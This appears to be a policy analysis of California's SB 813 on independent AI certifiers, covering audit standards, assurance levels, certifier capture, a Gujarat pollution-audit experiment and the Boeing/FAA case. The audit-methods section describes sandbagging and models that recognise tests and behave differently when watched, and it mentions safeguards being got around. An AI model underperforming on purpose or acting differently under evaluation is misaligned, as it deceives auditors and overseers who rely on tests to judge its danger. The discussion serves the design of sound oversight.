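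*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes a trade-off between detailed specifications and broad principles. Detailed specifications give developers clear guidance, but they go out of date quickly and are hard for a central body to maintain. Principles such as fairness and accountability last longer but give little guidance on how to build or use a system. Mueller and Yoo favor voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society write together. They call this approach "second-best", meaning that they compare it with the regulation governments can realistically provide rather than with an ideal.

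The supporters are right about the state of knowledge. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria existed for auditing frontier AI, so a legislature has none to enact. But this lack of knowledge excuses vague criteria only if certifiers learn which precautions work and outsiders can check that they have. Both depend on what certifiers measure, what they publish, and whether anyone can compare their results.

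Ball proposes that certifiers publish their standards, which would let rivals and academics point out tests that are too easy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors also register their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. This would stop an auditor from quietly lowering the pass mark when a client misses it. But a developer could train its model on published test questions, and some questions about biological weapons contain dangerous information. A certifier could publish its methods and pass marks, keep the questions secret, and let a public body inspect them.

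Certifiers also need to find out whether their standards prevent harm. Catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to rely on as evidence, so smaller failures are more useful. Brundage and colleagues cite aviation's compulsory incident reporting and the lesson from safety engineering that near misses often give early warning of an accident. If a certifier passed ten models and outside researchers got around the safeguards of eight of them within a month, the certifier would learn that its standard was too weak, perhaps before anybody was hurt.

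Comparing certifiers is harder. One that passes 90% of its clients may have an easier standard than one that passes 50%, or it may have more careful clients. The state could find out by having both examine the same model, but only if they reported at least some results in the same terms. Supporters of having several certifiers, however, want them to experiment with different methods. Brundage and colleagues would standardize the steps of an audit, from setting its scope to reporting the results, but let auditors choose their own tests. That would make audits easier to compare, although two auditors using different tests could still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

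The 2025 bill would have required certifiers to send the attorney general and the legislature an annual report with aggregated information on their work, and to keep their documents for ten years. But each certifier would have developed its own measures, so the reports might have been impossible to compare.

### Two published standards, and then none

The January 2026 text kept both "acceptable mitigation of risk" and "heightened care", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The June text replaced them with two standards that a public commission would write: a minimum standard, and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. Under the advanced standard, an auditor would assess a system's safety and reliability, its foreseeable risks, the measures against those risks, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. The auditor would also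 consider whether the system needed monitoring after release.

The most important criterion was whether the system's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people it affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. A chatbot for teenagers would presumably have to meet a stricter standard than a tool for software engineers. "Appropriate" is no more precise than "acceptable", but the commission would have had to define it in a published standard before auditors applied it. In July, McNerney agreed that the advanced standards must contain "objective and clearly defined criteria". Each published standard would also have to identify the kind of system and any state law it applied to.

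This was a better answer to the CITED coalition's complaint than anything in the 2025 bill, because a public body would have made the main decisions openly. But if the commission did not know how to measure the risk of a model helping terrorists, a statute requiring objective criteria would not have changed that. The July amendments also replaced an annual review of the standards with a "regular" one, so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing them. That made the workload more realistic but gave less assurance that the standards would keep up with the technology.

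TechNet objected to the phrase "substantially exceeds", arguing that if each state decided for itself what substantially exceeded the law, developers might face several technically incompatible sets of best practices. In August, the Business Software Alliance's *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* (2026) objected that the state was putting "the cart before the horse" by creating an auditing and standards regime before the infrastructure to support it existed. A year earlier, BSA had opposed AB 1405, the bill on AI auditors, partly because it considered the auditing field immature.

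The day after McNerney removed the commission and both standards, the Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the change but argued that the legislature should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine. Otherwise, it warned, designation might favor particular methods before anyone knew which were best. It also complained that the bill did not require applicants to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods.

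These criticisms are worth taking seriously, although the alliance's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies that auditors might examine. But waiting for the standards bodies that the Chamber of Commerce favors would take many years, and developers will release many models in that time. Auditors may also need to try methods on real companies to learn which ones work.

The enacted law, as reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy, has criteria for designating certifiers but none for certification itself. It sets no minimum for the risk-assessment ability, expertise or independence of applicants to be certifiers. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Government Operations Agency has to work out how to tell good ones from bad.

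| Text | How the state judges a certifier | How a certifier judges a developer or system |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Whether its plan ensures "acceptable mitigation of risk" | Whether the developer exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices |
| January 2026 | The same phrase, with the applicant proposing its own definition of acceptable risk | The same phrase, "heightened care" |
| June and July 2026 | Whether it can assess safety, identify risks and verify that the level of risk is appropriate | Whether the system substantially exceeds legal minimums, under a published standard |
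| Enacted, September 2026 | Whether it can assess risk and has expert staff and independence | No criteria |

IVOs must file annual summaries, which may help outsiders judge their methods, but the law does not require them to report how many developers they examined, how many did badly, or what went wrong afterward. The agency could ask for this information in its criteria, and without it the state will not learn whether IVOs make AI safer.

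### Process standards and outcome standards

The Business Software Alliance wants California to rely on existing standards and frameworks. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has published more than 20 AI-related standards, and NIST has published an AI Risk Management Framework. How useful these documents are to a certifier depends on what kind of standard they contain.

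A process standard specifies how an organization should work, and an outcome standard specifies the result it should achieve. Mueller and Yoo draw a related distinction between management standards, which concern an organization's practices, and technical standards, which may specify how a product behaves or how to test it. A technical standard that only sets a testing procedure is not an outcome standard, because it does not require the product to achieve a particular result.

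ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for organizations that develop or use AI. It requires a policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and impacts, internal audits and continual improvement. An outside body can certify that an organization meets it. NIST's framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance that groups risk management under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify companies against it.

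Both documents are mainly about process. An auditor could use them to check whether a developer looks for risks systematically, makes someone responsible for them and records that person's decisions. Neither sets a limit on how often a model may help someone attack a hospital's computers. The organization chooses how much risk to accept, so a certifier that relied on either document alone would leave the developer to decide what "acceptable mitigation of risk" means.

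### What an auditor can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four groups of dangers: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. They checked these groups against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The groups covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that did little harm. SB 53, however, does not cover the social harms.

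The auditor can start with the developer's documents, such as its safety policy, release checklists and reports of past incidents. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Documents can show that a company had a rule against releasing a model before testing was complete. They may also expose a contradiction, such as a release date before the final test. They are weaker evidence of what people did, because the company wrote them and may have chosen which ones to hand over.

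Interviews help the auditor compare the documents with practice. An engineer might explain, for example, that staff usually complete the checklist after a release, even though a manager described a careful release process. Brundage and colleagues would interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams, since employees may mention a habit of skipping steps that no document records. Employees can also be mistaken, or hold back out of loyalty or fear for their jobs, so the auditor still has to examine the systems.

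With black-box access, an auditor sends requests to a model and sees only the answers. This is enough to find some faults. The Assembly committee recounts that in 2020, Twitter users noticed that the company's photo-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed. But black-box tests reveal little about why a model answered as it did. An auditor with deeper access can examine some of the model's internal workings or switch off its safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows how much harm the model could do if somebody got around them.

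As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an outsider run tests while protecting both the tests and the model, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Auditors can then use a private set of problems to measure whether a model has a dangerous skill, repeat some of the developer's tests to check its reported results, and hire experts to attack the safeguards. If the model gives working instructions for a weapon even once, the auditors know it can. A pass is harder to interpret, because the questions may have leaked into the model's training data or may not measure the intended skill, and the testers may have been less skillful than a determined criminal.

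The model may also perform differently because it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for instance to stay below a threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might also refuse every dangerous request from the auditor and then help a customer with the same request. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. The auditor could make the tests resemble real use more closely, or read the working text that some models produce before they answer. That text might show that the model had recognized a test, but the model could also have recognized one without mentioning it there. Brundage and colleagues propose that more thorough audits use access to the model's internal workings to look for sandbagging, though they do not claim that this would always find it.

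After release, the auditor needs to know that customers are using the system it examined. A developer may update the model, connect it to new tools or relax a filter, and an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Automated monitoring can detect some of these changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certification lapse or drop to a lower status when an important assumption behind it no longer holds. But experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review, and in December 2025 outside assessments still covered only a single point in time.

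Even accurate findings about a single system can mislead people about the company. An auditor might approve the main product while a riskier model runs inside the company. A model that is safe in a chat window might cause harm when other software chains many of its actions. A developer might secure its public service but store the model where thieves could copy it and run it without safeguards. The April 2025 amendments to SB 813, which confined certification to particular models and applications, would have made such oversights more likely.

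### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company is unsafe. The costs below are their rough estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
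|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests expose; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of favorable test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
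| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

By January 2026, auditors had carried out only early examples of AAL-1, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 might become possible by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible with the technology of the time. Many of them work for organizations that test or audit AI, and one works for Fathom, so they may gain from demand for audits. This makes their admissions about what auditors would miss more credible.

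The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that, in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The time limit, the kind of access and the word "reliably" all qualify this claim, and a certificate that simply called the model safe would leave out those qualifications. Under the 2025 bill, a certificate based on such an audit could have given a developer a full defense in court.

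### One developer, two standards

Suppose a developer wants a certificate for a model with safeguards to stop it from writing code that attacks hospital equipment. A process standard requires a written policy on misuse, testing before every release by people outside the product team, a record of each flaw, and a decision by a named executive on whether to release the model. The developer's testers spent six weeks on the model and found 40 ways around its safeguards. Engineers fixed 38. The executive recorded her reasons for accepting the other two and approved the release. The certifier reads the files, interviews the testers and passes the developer.

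An outcome standard instead allows skilled testers to obtain working attack code in no more than 1% of their attempts. The certifier's testers succeed in 20 of 500 attempts, or 4%. A model that met the standard would be extremely unlikely to give that result by chance, so the developer fails, although its conduct has not changed.

A second developer has no policy and no testers, but its model is too weak to write the code. It fails the process standard but passes the outcome standard, because its model never succeeds in 500 attempts. If its next model is much stronger, the company may not notice the danger before release. A process standard gives some protection against future mistakes that a test of the current model cannot detect.

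Even the outcome standard, which looks more objective, depends on someone's choice of 1% as the limit. If 10,000 people a year tried to obtain the code and succeeded as often as the testers, a model exactly at the limit would help 100 of them. A legislature might instead set the limit at 1 in 10,000 attempts, or one success a year. To be 95% confident that a model met that limit, the certifier would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. One expert would need about 15 years to make them at an hour each. Software could make the attempts faster, but it might be a weaker attacker than a skilled person. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real attacks and that the model does not recognize them as tests.

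A certifier could demand both good practice and good results, and report them separately. SB 813 as enacted does not require this. Its covered AI audits check a company's internal controls, so they are closer to the process standard. If the agency identified a process standard for such audits, the developer whose model failed 4% of the time could offer its audit as relevant evidence in court. An injured patient would have to find out about the other test and explain to the jury why it mattered more.

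## How certifiers could be captured, and what keeps them independent

A certifier that works from vague criteria has to use its own judgment, and a developer can influence that judgment without bribing anyone. The certifier may want the developer to renew its contract, and its staff may have worked for the developer or hope to work there. The certifier also cannot test much unless the developer cooperates. Organizations that hope to become certifiers may also help write the law that will govern them.

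### Payment by the company under review

Neither Ball's framework nor the 2025 versions of SB 813 barred certifiers from charging the developers they judged. The enacted law, whose text GovBuddy reproduces, expressly allows an IVO to accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but forbids it to agree to terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the result.

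This prevents a developer from paying $1 million for a good report and nothing for a bad one, but the IVO still has an interest in being hired again. Suppose an IVO makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer that would otherwise stay for five more years. A damning report that drives the developer away would cost the IVO $2.5 million in profit, even though its fee for that report is the same whatever it concludes.

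Financial auditors have the same problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They tested such a reform with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

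### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

The reports were still unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under the ordinary system were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the readings taken by independent teams were over it. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

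The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
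3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement cannot have come only from choosing more honest auditors.

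About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. The evidence that reports became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that pollution fell.

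The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, back-checks alone might do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomized that change.

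| Feature in Gujarat | SB 813 (March 2025) | Ball's framework | SB 813 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | No | No | No |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | No | No | No |
| Outsiders repeat a random sample of the checks | No | No, but the commission audits certifiers periodically | No |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No | No | No |
| Bad results have consequences for the company | It can lose its certificate and full defense | It can lose its protection from misuse suits | None under this law |

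The enacted law's phrase "reasonable market rates" seems less reassuring given that the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for a proper audit. A developer that only wants a favorable report has no reason to pay for months of skilled testing, and IVOs may offer less testing to compete for its business. The ban on pay that depends on results would probably still allow an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's, since an auditor could earn it whether the report was favorable or unfavorable.

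Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the state could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. California may have only a handful of IVOs, and a developer that disliked the one it was assigned could go without an audit. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to other industries. But Gujarat's original rules, like SB 813's, relied on qualifications and the threat of losing a credential, and they did not prevent widespread false reporting.

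### Staff, shares and the next job

People who understand frontier models often learned about them at frontier developers, and some still own shares in their former employers. Ball recognized this as a key challenge for his framework and suggested three possible rules. Certifiers' employees could be required to sell those shares, people who had recently worked in the industry could be kept off certifiers' boards, and the statute could cap the proportion of staff with industry experience.

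Each rule has a weakness. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so a strict divestment rule might exclude some of the best candidates. A limit on board membership does not affect the engineers who run the tests, and a cap on the share of all staff who come from the industry might not affect them much either. Under a 30% cap, a certifier with 20 employees could still hire six people from one developer and assign all of them to the team that examines it.

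AB 1405, the companion law on AI auditors, is more specific. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not assign someone to an audit if that person was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The auditor also may not evaluate its own earlier work, or carry out an audit if it has a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The last rule should exclude a firm with a large shareholding in the developer.

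Earlier versions of the bill, as summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), were stricter and barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the enacted rule, an engineer who worked on a developer's chatbot until six months ago may be able to audit the developer's cybersecurity. The earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law prohibits them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

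The second change, a 12-month wait before testers can join a developer they have audited, matters more. A tester who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason to please it, and the enacted law allows the tester to apply as soon as the audit ends. The wait would weaken that temptation, but it would also make the work less attractive to people whom developers are eager to hire. Legislators could have reduced this drawback by applying the wait only to senior auditors who sign or approve reports.

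The 12-month rule is also limited to covered AI audits. An IVO that tests only how dangerous a model is may not be doing such an audit, so it might have to satisfy only SB 813's more general independence criteria. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of AB 1405's independence rules because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them.

### Access and a short list of clients

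A certifier needs the developer's help to examine models before release, read internal records and interview staff. A developer that resented a critical report could respond slowly to requests during the next audit, or offer only the access any customer can buy. The certifier would then have to choose between a weaker audit and a dispute with its client.

The developer may also control when the certifier inspects it. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly that day, while the back-checks came without warning. An AI developer that knows the dates of an audit could tighten its filters or assign more people to monitoring for a few weeks.

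SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to consider whether an IVO reaches its conclusions free from the assessed company's control. But an IVO that is free to reach its own conclusions can still lack the access it needs to find important problems. AB 1405 partly addresses this by requiring the report on a covered audit to describe the audit's limitations. If a developer refuses to let the auditor test a model without its safeguards, the report should say so. SB 813 has no such requirement for IVO work that isn't a covered audit.

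All these pressures are stronger when a certifier has few clients. An accounting firm with 100 equal clients loses 1% of its revenue when one leaves, but a certifier with four equal clients loses a quarter. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialized certifier may never have many more than four clients. It could also certify smaller AI companies or rely partly on donations, though donors can have their own interests.

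A shortage of certifiers could also make the state reluctant to punish them. Under Ball's framework, revoking a certifier's license removes legal protection from every developer it certified. He calls this a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. If one certifier covered three of the five leading developers, the commission might hesitate even then, because revocation would expose all three to lawsuits for what might be the fault of one. A certifier that understood this would have less to fear from the commission.

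### Fathom's part in the law

Fathom sponsored SB 813 in 2025 and hoped to work under it. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to become MROs. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO. The coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute doubted that any organization in the country except perhaps Fathom could meet the bill's requirements.

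Fathom also had ties to the best-known argument for the idea, Ball's framework. Ball was a fellow there when he published it, and he thanked three people from Fathom in it. He disclosed the affiliation and said the views were his own. He also had positions at two other research organizations, so these ties do not show that Fathom directed his work.

Fathom describes itself as a nonprofit in *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025). In a statement accompanying its *Open Letter*, it says that philanthropists fund its work and that it takes no corporate donations. The letter's signatories, scholars and researchers who supported SB 813, included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists. Support for the bill therefore extended beyond people who might earn money from certification.

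The funding policy reduces the risk that developers influence Fathom through gifts. But a certifier's fees are not donations, so if Fathom became an IVO, it could keep the policy and still depend on developers for most of its income. A philanthropist may also own shares in AI companies. The April 2025 amendments partly addressed these problems by requiring rules for MROs to report on their donors and certification revenue.

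Fathom has promoted the model beyond California. In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman expected a refined version of SB 813 and similar bills in two other states. Virginia passed a law to study IVOs in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature later authorized a pilot program. A certifier that several states recognized could serve a much larger market.

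The final version of SB 813 is evidence that Fathom did not control the legislature. Lawmakers removed the requirement to designate at least one certifier, as well as the legal protection that would have given developers their strongest reason to hire one. Fathom still supported the bill. But if Fathom applies to become an IVO, the agency will have to evaluate the sponsor of the bill that contains the agency's instructions.

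### The complaint that industry was shut out

Business groups thought the 2025 bill gave developers too small a role in MROs. TechNet warned the Senate Judiciary Committee that industry's views might be underrepresented, which would make it harder to write standards that work in practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the "exclusion of industry participation" and argued that companies know how to apply requirements at scale and across many uses.

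Certifiers do need developers' expertise. A certifier that has never run a service with 100 million users might require human review of every suspicious conversation without realizing how many people that would take. But a developer can explain this without sitting on the certifier's board or choosing who examines its models. Advice on a general standard also affects every company, whereas influence over a particular audit benefits only the company being audited.

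The enacted law roughly follows this division. It gives engineers from competing AI companies a place in the agency's working groups and requires the agency to consider standards that developers have published. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to shape a standard around its own product, but all of them might prefer an easy standard. The law doesn't limit industry's share of the seats, so that share will depend on whom the agency invites.

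### Rules for detecting and removing a captured certifier

| Text | Main independence rules | Who checks | When the state can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (March 2025) | Attorney general considers independence from industry | The certifier audits itself every year | Any of five grounds for revocation |
| SB 813 (May 2025) | Attorney general writes rules on conflicts of interest | The certifier, with added reporting on boards, donors and revenue | The same five grounds |
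| Ball's framework | "Demonstrated independence", possibly with limits on shares, boards and staff | The commission, through periodic audits | Negligence or misfeasance |
| SB 813 (enacted) | No pay tied to results; no operational or management dependence on the assessed company | The agency, partly through the IVO's annual report | Under procedures that must consider six kinds of failing |
| AB 1405 (enacted) | The 12-month rule and bans on conflicting interests | The agency, which can investigate alleged violations | A violation is grounds for removal from the registry |

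The self-audit in the March 2025 bill covered the certifier's board, resources, funding and representation of civil society. The certifier would send the findings to the attorney general, but nobody else had to verify them. A certifier that depended on one developer for half its income could conclude that its judgment was unaffected. The bill did not specify how much independence was enough, so the attorney general would have had no clear basis for disagreeing.

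The attorney general could revoke a designation on any of five grounds:

- The certifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The certifier systematically failed to follow its plan.
- A material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- A model or application it had certified caused significant harm.

Only the third ground for revocation directly concerned capture, and it required a change. It might not have applied if a certifier had been too close to the industry from the start and the attorney general had misjudged it. The fifth ground would have applied only after someone had been hurt. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill offered no penalty milder than revocation, so the attorney general might have had to choose between an extreme response and none.

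The enacted SB 813 improves on this. The agency's procedures must provide for suspension as well as termination, and must require it to consider conflicts of interest whether or not anything has changed since the designation. The agency must also consider conduct that reasonably calls an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question, failures to follow appropriate standards, and poor documentation. Harm from a system that an IVO has assessed is no longer a separate factor. This is fairer to an honest IVO that missed an obscure flaw, but the agency should still review the IVO's work when such harm occurs.

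The law does not require IVOs to disclose in their annual reports what share of their income comes from each client, or how many of their staff later join the companies they assessed. The agency could ask for both in its application requirements. AB 1405 provides another source of information by letting the public report misconduct by registered auditors and forbidding auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers on their staff.

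### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

These rules work only if the state can tell a good certifier from a bad one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) struggled to do this with Boeing. The FAA decides whether new aircraft are safe enough to fly, but federal law lets it delegate much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had only a few dozen staff.

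Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS that could push the airplane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. An international panel of aviation regulators convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the FAA's supervising office knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

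The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who did the FAA's work. In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of a survey Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the employees who responded, 39% had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Later in 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do delegated work and prohibited companies from interfering with the people who did it.

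An IVO should be more independent than Boeing's certification staff, who worked for the company they were checking. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA announced that it would consider moving some of the delegated work to independent third parties.

But the FAA also depended on the people it supervised to tell it what mattered, and independence would not solve that problem. An AI certifier could make an honest mistake about a model, or fail to learn about a late change, and a state agency without its own experts might never notice. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and could ground them, while California's agency is only beginning to supervise AI auditors, and SB 813 gives it no power to stop a developer from releasing a model.

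### Whether California can supervise its certifiers

In 2025, several groups besides the Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to judge an applicant's plan and questioned whether it had the resources for such a large new duty.

The attorney general might also have been reluctant to admit that designating a certifier had been a mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that, with developers and operators immune, a victim's family might have nobody left to hold responsible except the office that had designated the certifier. The change to a rebuttable presumption, which covered only developers, would have reduced this problem by leaving more people for the family to sue.

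Moving the work to the Government Operations Agency brought it closer to the state's technology staff, but did not guarantee that anyone there could evaluate a frontier model. The governor's executive order requires the agency to publish its criteria and its procedures for suspending IVOs by May 1, 2027, according to Mondaq. That is less than eight months after he signed it. SB 813 provides no money for the work. AB 1405 creates a fund from auditors' registration fees, but the agency can use the money only to administer AB 1405, and only after the legislature appropriates it.

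The agency may consult auditors, IVOs, developers, universities and civil society groups. If it cannot afford its own experts, it may have to rely for technical advice on the auditors and IVOs it supervises and the developers who pay their fees. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have made commissioners wait a year before taking a job with an IVO. The enacted law has no similar rule for the agency's staff, so an official could help designate an IVO and then go to work for it, unless the state's general ethics rules prevented this.

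A small agency could still use something like Gujarat's back-checks. It might hire university researchers to repeat a random fifth of an IVO's tests, which would take far fewer experts than supervising every audit. Comparing the two sets of results would be harder than comparing pollution readings, because testers differ in skill and the developer might have updated the model since the first test. As a condition of designation, the agency could require an IVO to preserve its test records and cooperate with the second team. The agency would also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, which SB 813 does not require the developer to give.

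## Whether competition among certifiers lowers standards

A developer that dislikes one certifier's findings may be able to hire another, so even a certifier with no ties to the industry has to consider what its rivals offer. Ball welcomes this competition and expects it to hold down compliance costs and produce better ways of checking AI systems. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee predicted in April 2025 that certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. Both predictions assume that certifiers will offer what developers want to buy, so whether standards rise or fall depends on why developers want a certificate and who can tell a good one from a bad one.

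### What developers would be buying

Suppose a strict certifier's requirements cost a developer $5 million a year more than a lax certifier's. If both certificates give the same protection in court, the developer saves $5 million a year by choosing the lax certifier, and the strict one has to relax its requirements or lose the client. Now suppose hospitals know the lax certifier misses dangerous faults, and together will pay $8 million a year more for a model the strict one has passed. The developer then gains $3 million a year by choosing the strict certifier, and the lax one has to improve.

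Hospitals will reward developers for choosing strict certifiers only if they care how accurate a certificate is and can judge its accuracy. A hospital that cannot judge will pay the same for a model whether its certifier is strict or lax. Many of the people at risk from a model are also not its customers. For example, a criminal might use a model to shut down a patient's dialysis machine. The patient did not choose the model and has no way to reward its developer for choosing a strict certifier.

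Strong legal protection makes an easy certificate more attractive to developers. Under the full defense in the March 2025 version of SB 813, a certificate from the laxest certifier would have protected a developer in court as well as any other. The enacted law gives developers much less reason to seek leniency, because an injured person's lawyer can attack a superficial audit, and a thorough one may help the developer more.

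Competition on cost can be harmless or even useful. A certifier that uses software to run the usual tests in a week instead of a month gives developers the same scrutiny for less money, which is the kind of improvement Ball hopes for. But outsiders may have trouble distinguishing it from a certifier that dropped three-quarters of the tests without saying so.

### Making clients share the penalty

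Ball's main safeguard is that when the commission revokes a certifier's license, every client loses its protection. In his example, Company B's poorly supervised models cause a major harm, and Company A loses its protection too because it chose the same lenient certifier.

A hypothetical example shows when the threat of revoking a certifier's license would deter developers from choosing a lax one. In this example, five developers use a lax certifier, and each saves $5 million a year by doing so. Each has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a major harm, so the chance that at least one does is about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). If the commission is certain to respond by revoking the license, and protection is worth $100 million to each client, each client's expected loss is $4.9 million a year. This is slightly less than the $5 million saved, so the lax certifier is still the better choice.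 If protection is worth $200 million, the expected loss is $9.8 million, and every client would do better with a strict certifier, assuming the strict certifier's license is not at risk.

| Clients of the lax certifier | Chance of revocation after a major harm | Value of protection to each client | Expected yearly loss per client | Does a $5 million saving outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 100% | $100 million | $4.9 million | Yes, barely |
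| Five | 100% | $200 million | $9.8 million | No |
| Two | 100% | $200 million | $4.0 million | Yes |
| Five | 50% | $200 million | $4.9 million | Yes, barely |

A certifier with few clients therefore worries them less, because fewer companies can trigger the penalty. The threat also weakens quickly if the commission might not carry it out.

Even $200 million may overstate the value of the protection. In the earlier illustration, complete protection from lawsuits was worth $10 million a year to a developer, so $200 million is 20 years' worth. Ball's framework does not stop a developer from switching to another certifier after a revocation. If Company A could get a new certificate within six months, it would lose only about $5 million worth of protection, and its expected loss would be about $245,000 a year. A statute could make developers wait several years before seeking a new certificate,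 which would strengthen the threat of revocation but heavily punish careful companies for a competitor's mistake.

Ball's example also assumes that everyone knows which certifier is lax. Company A sees how its own audit goes, but it cannot easily see how the certifier treats Company B, a competitor with secrets to protect.

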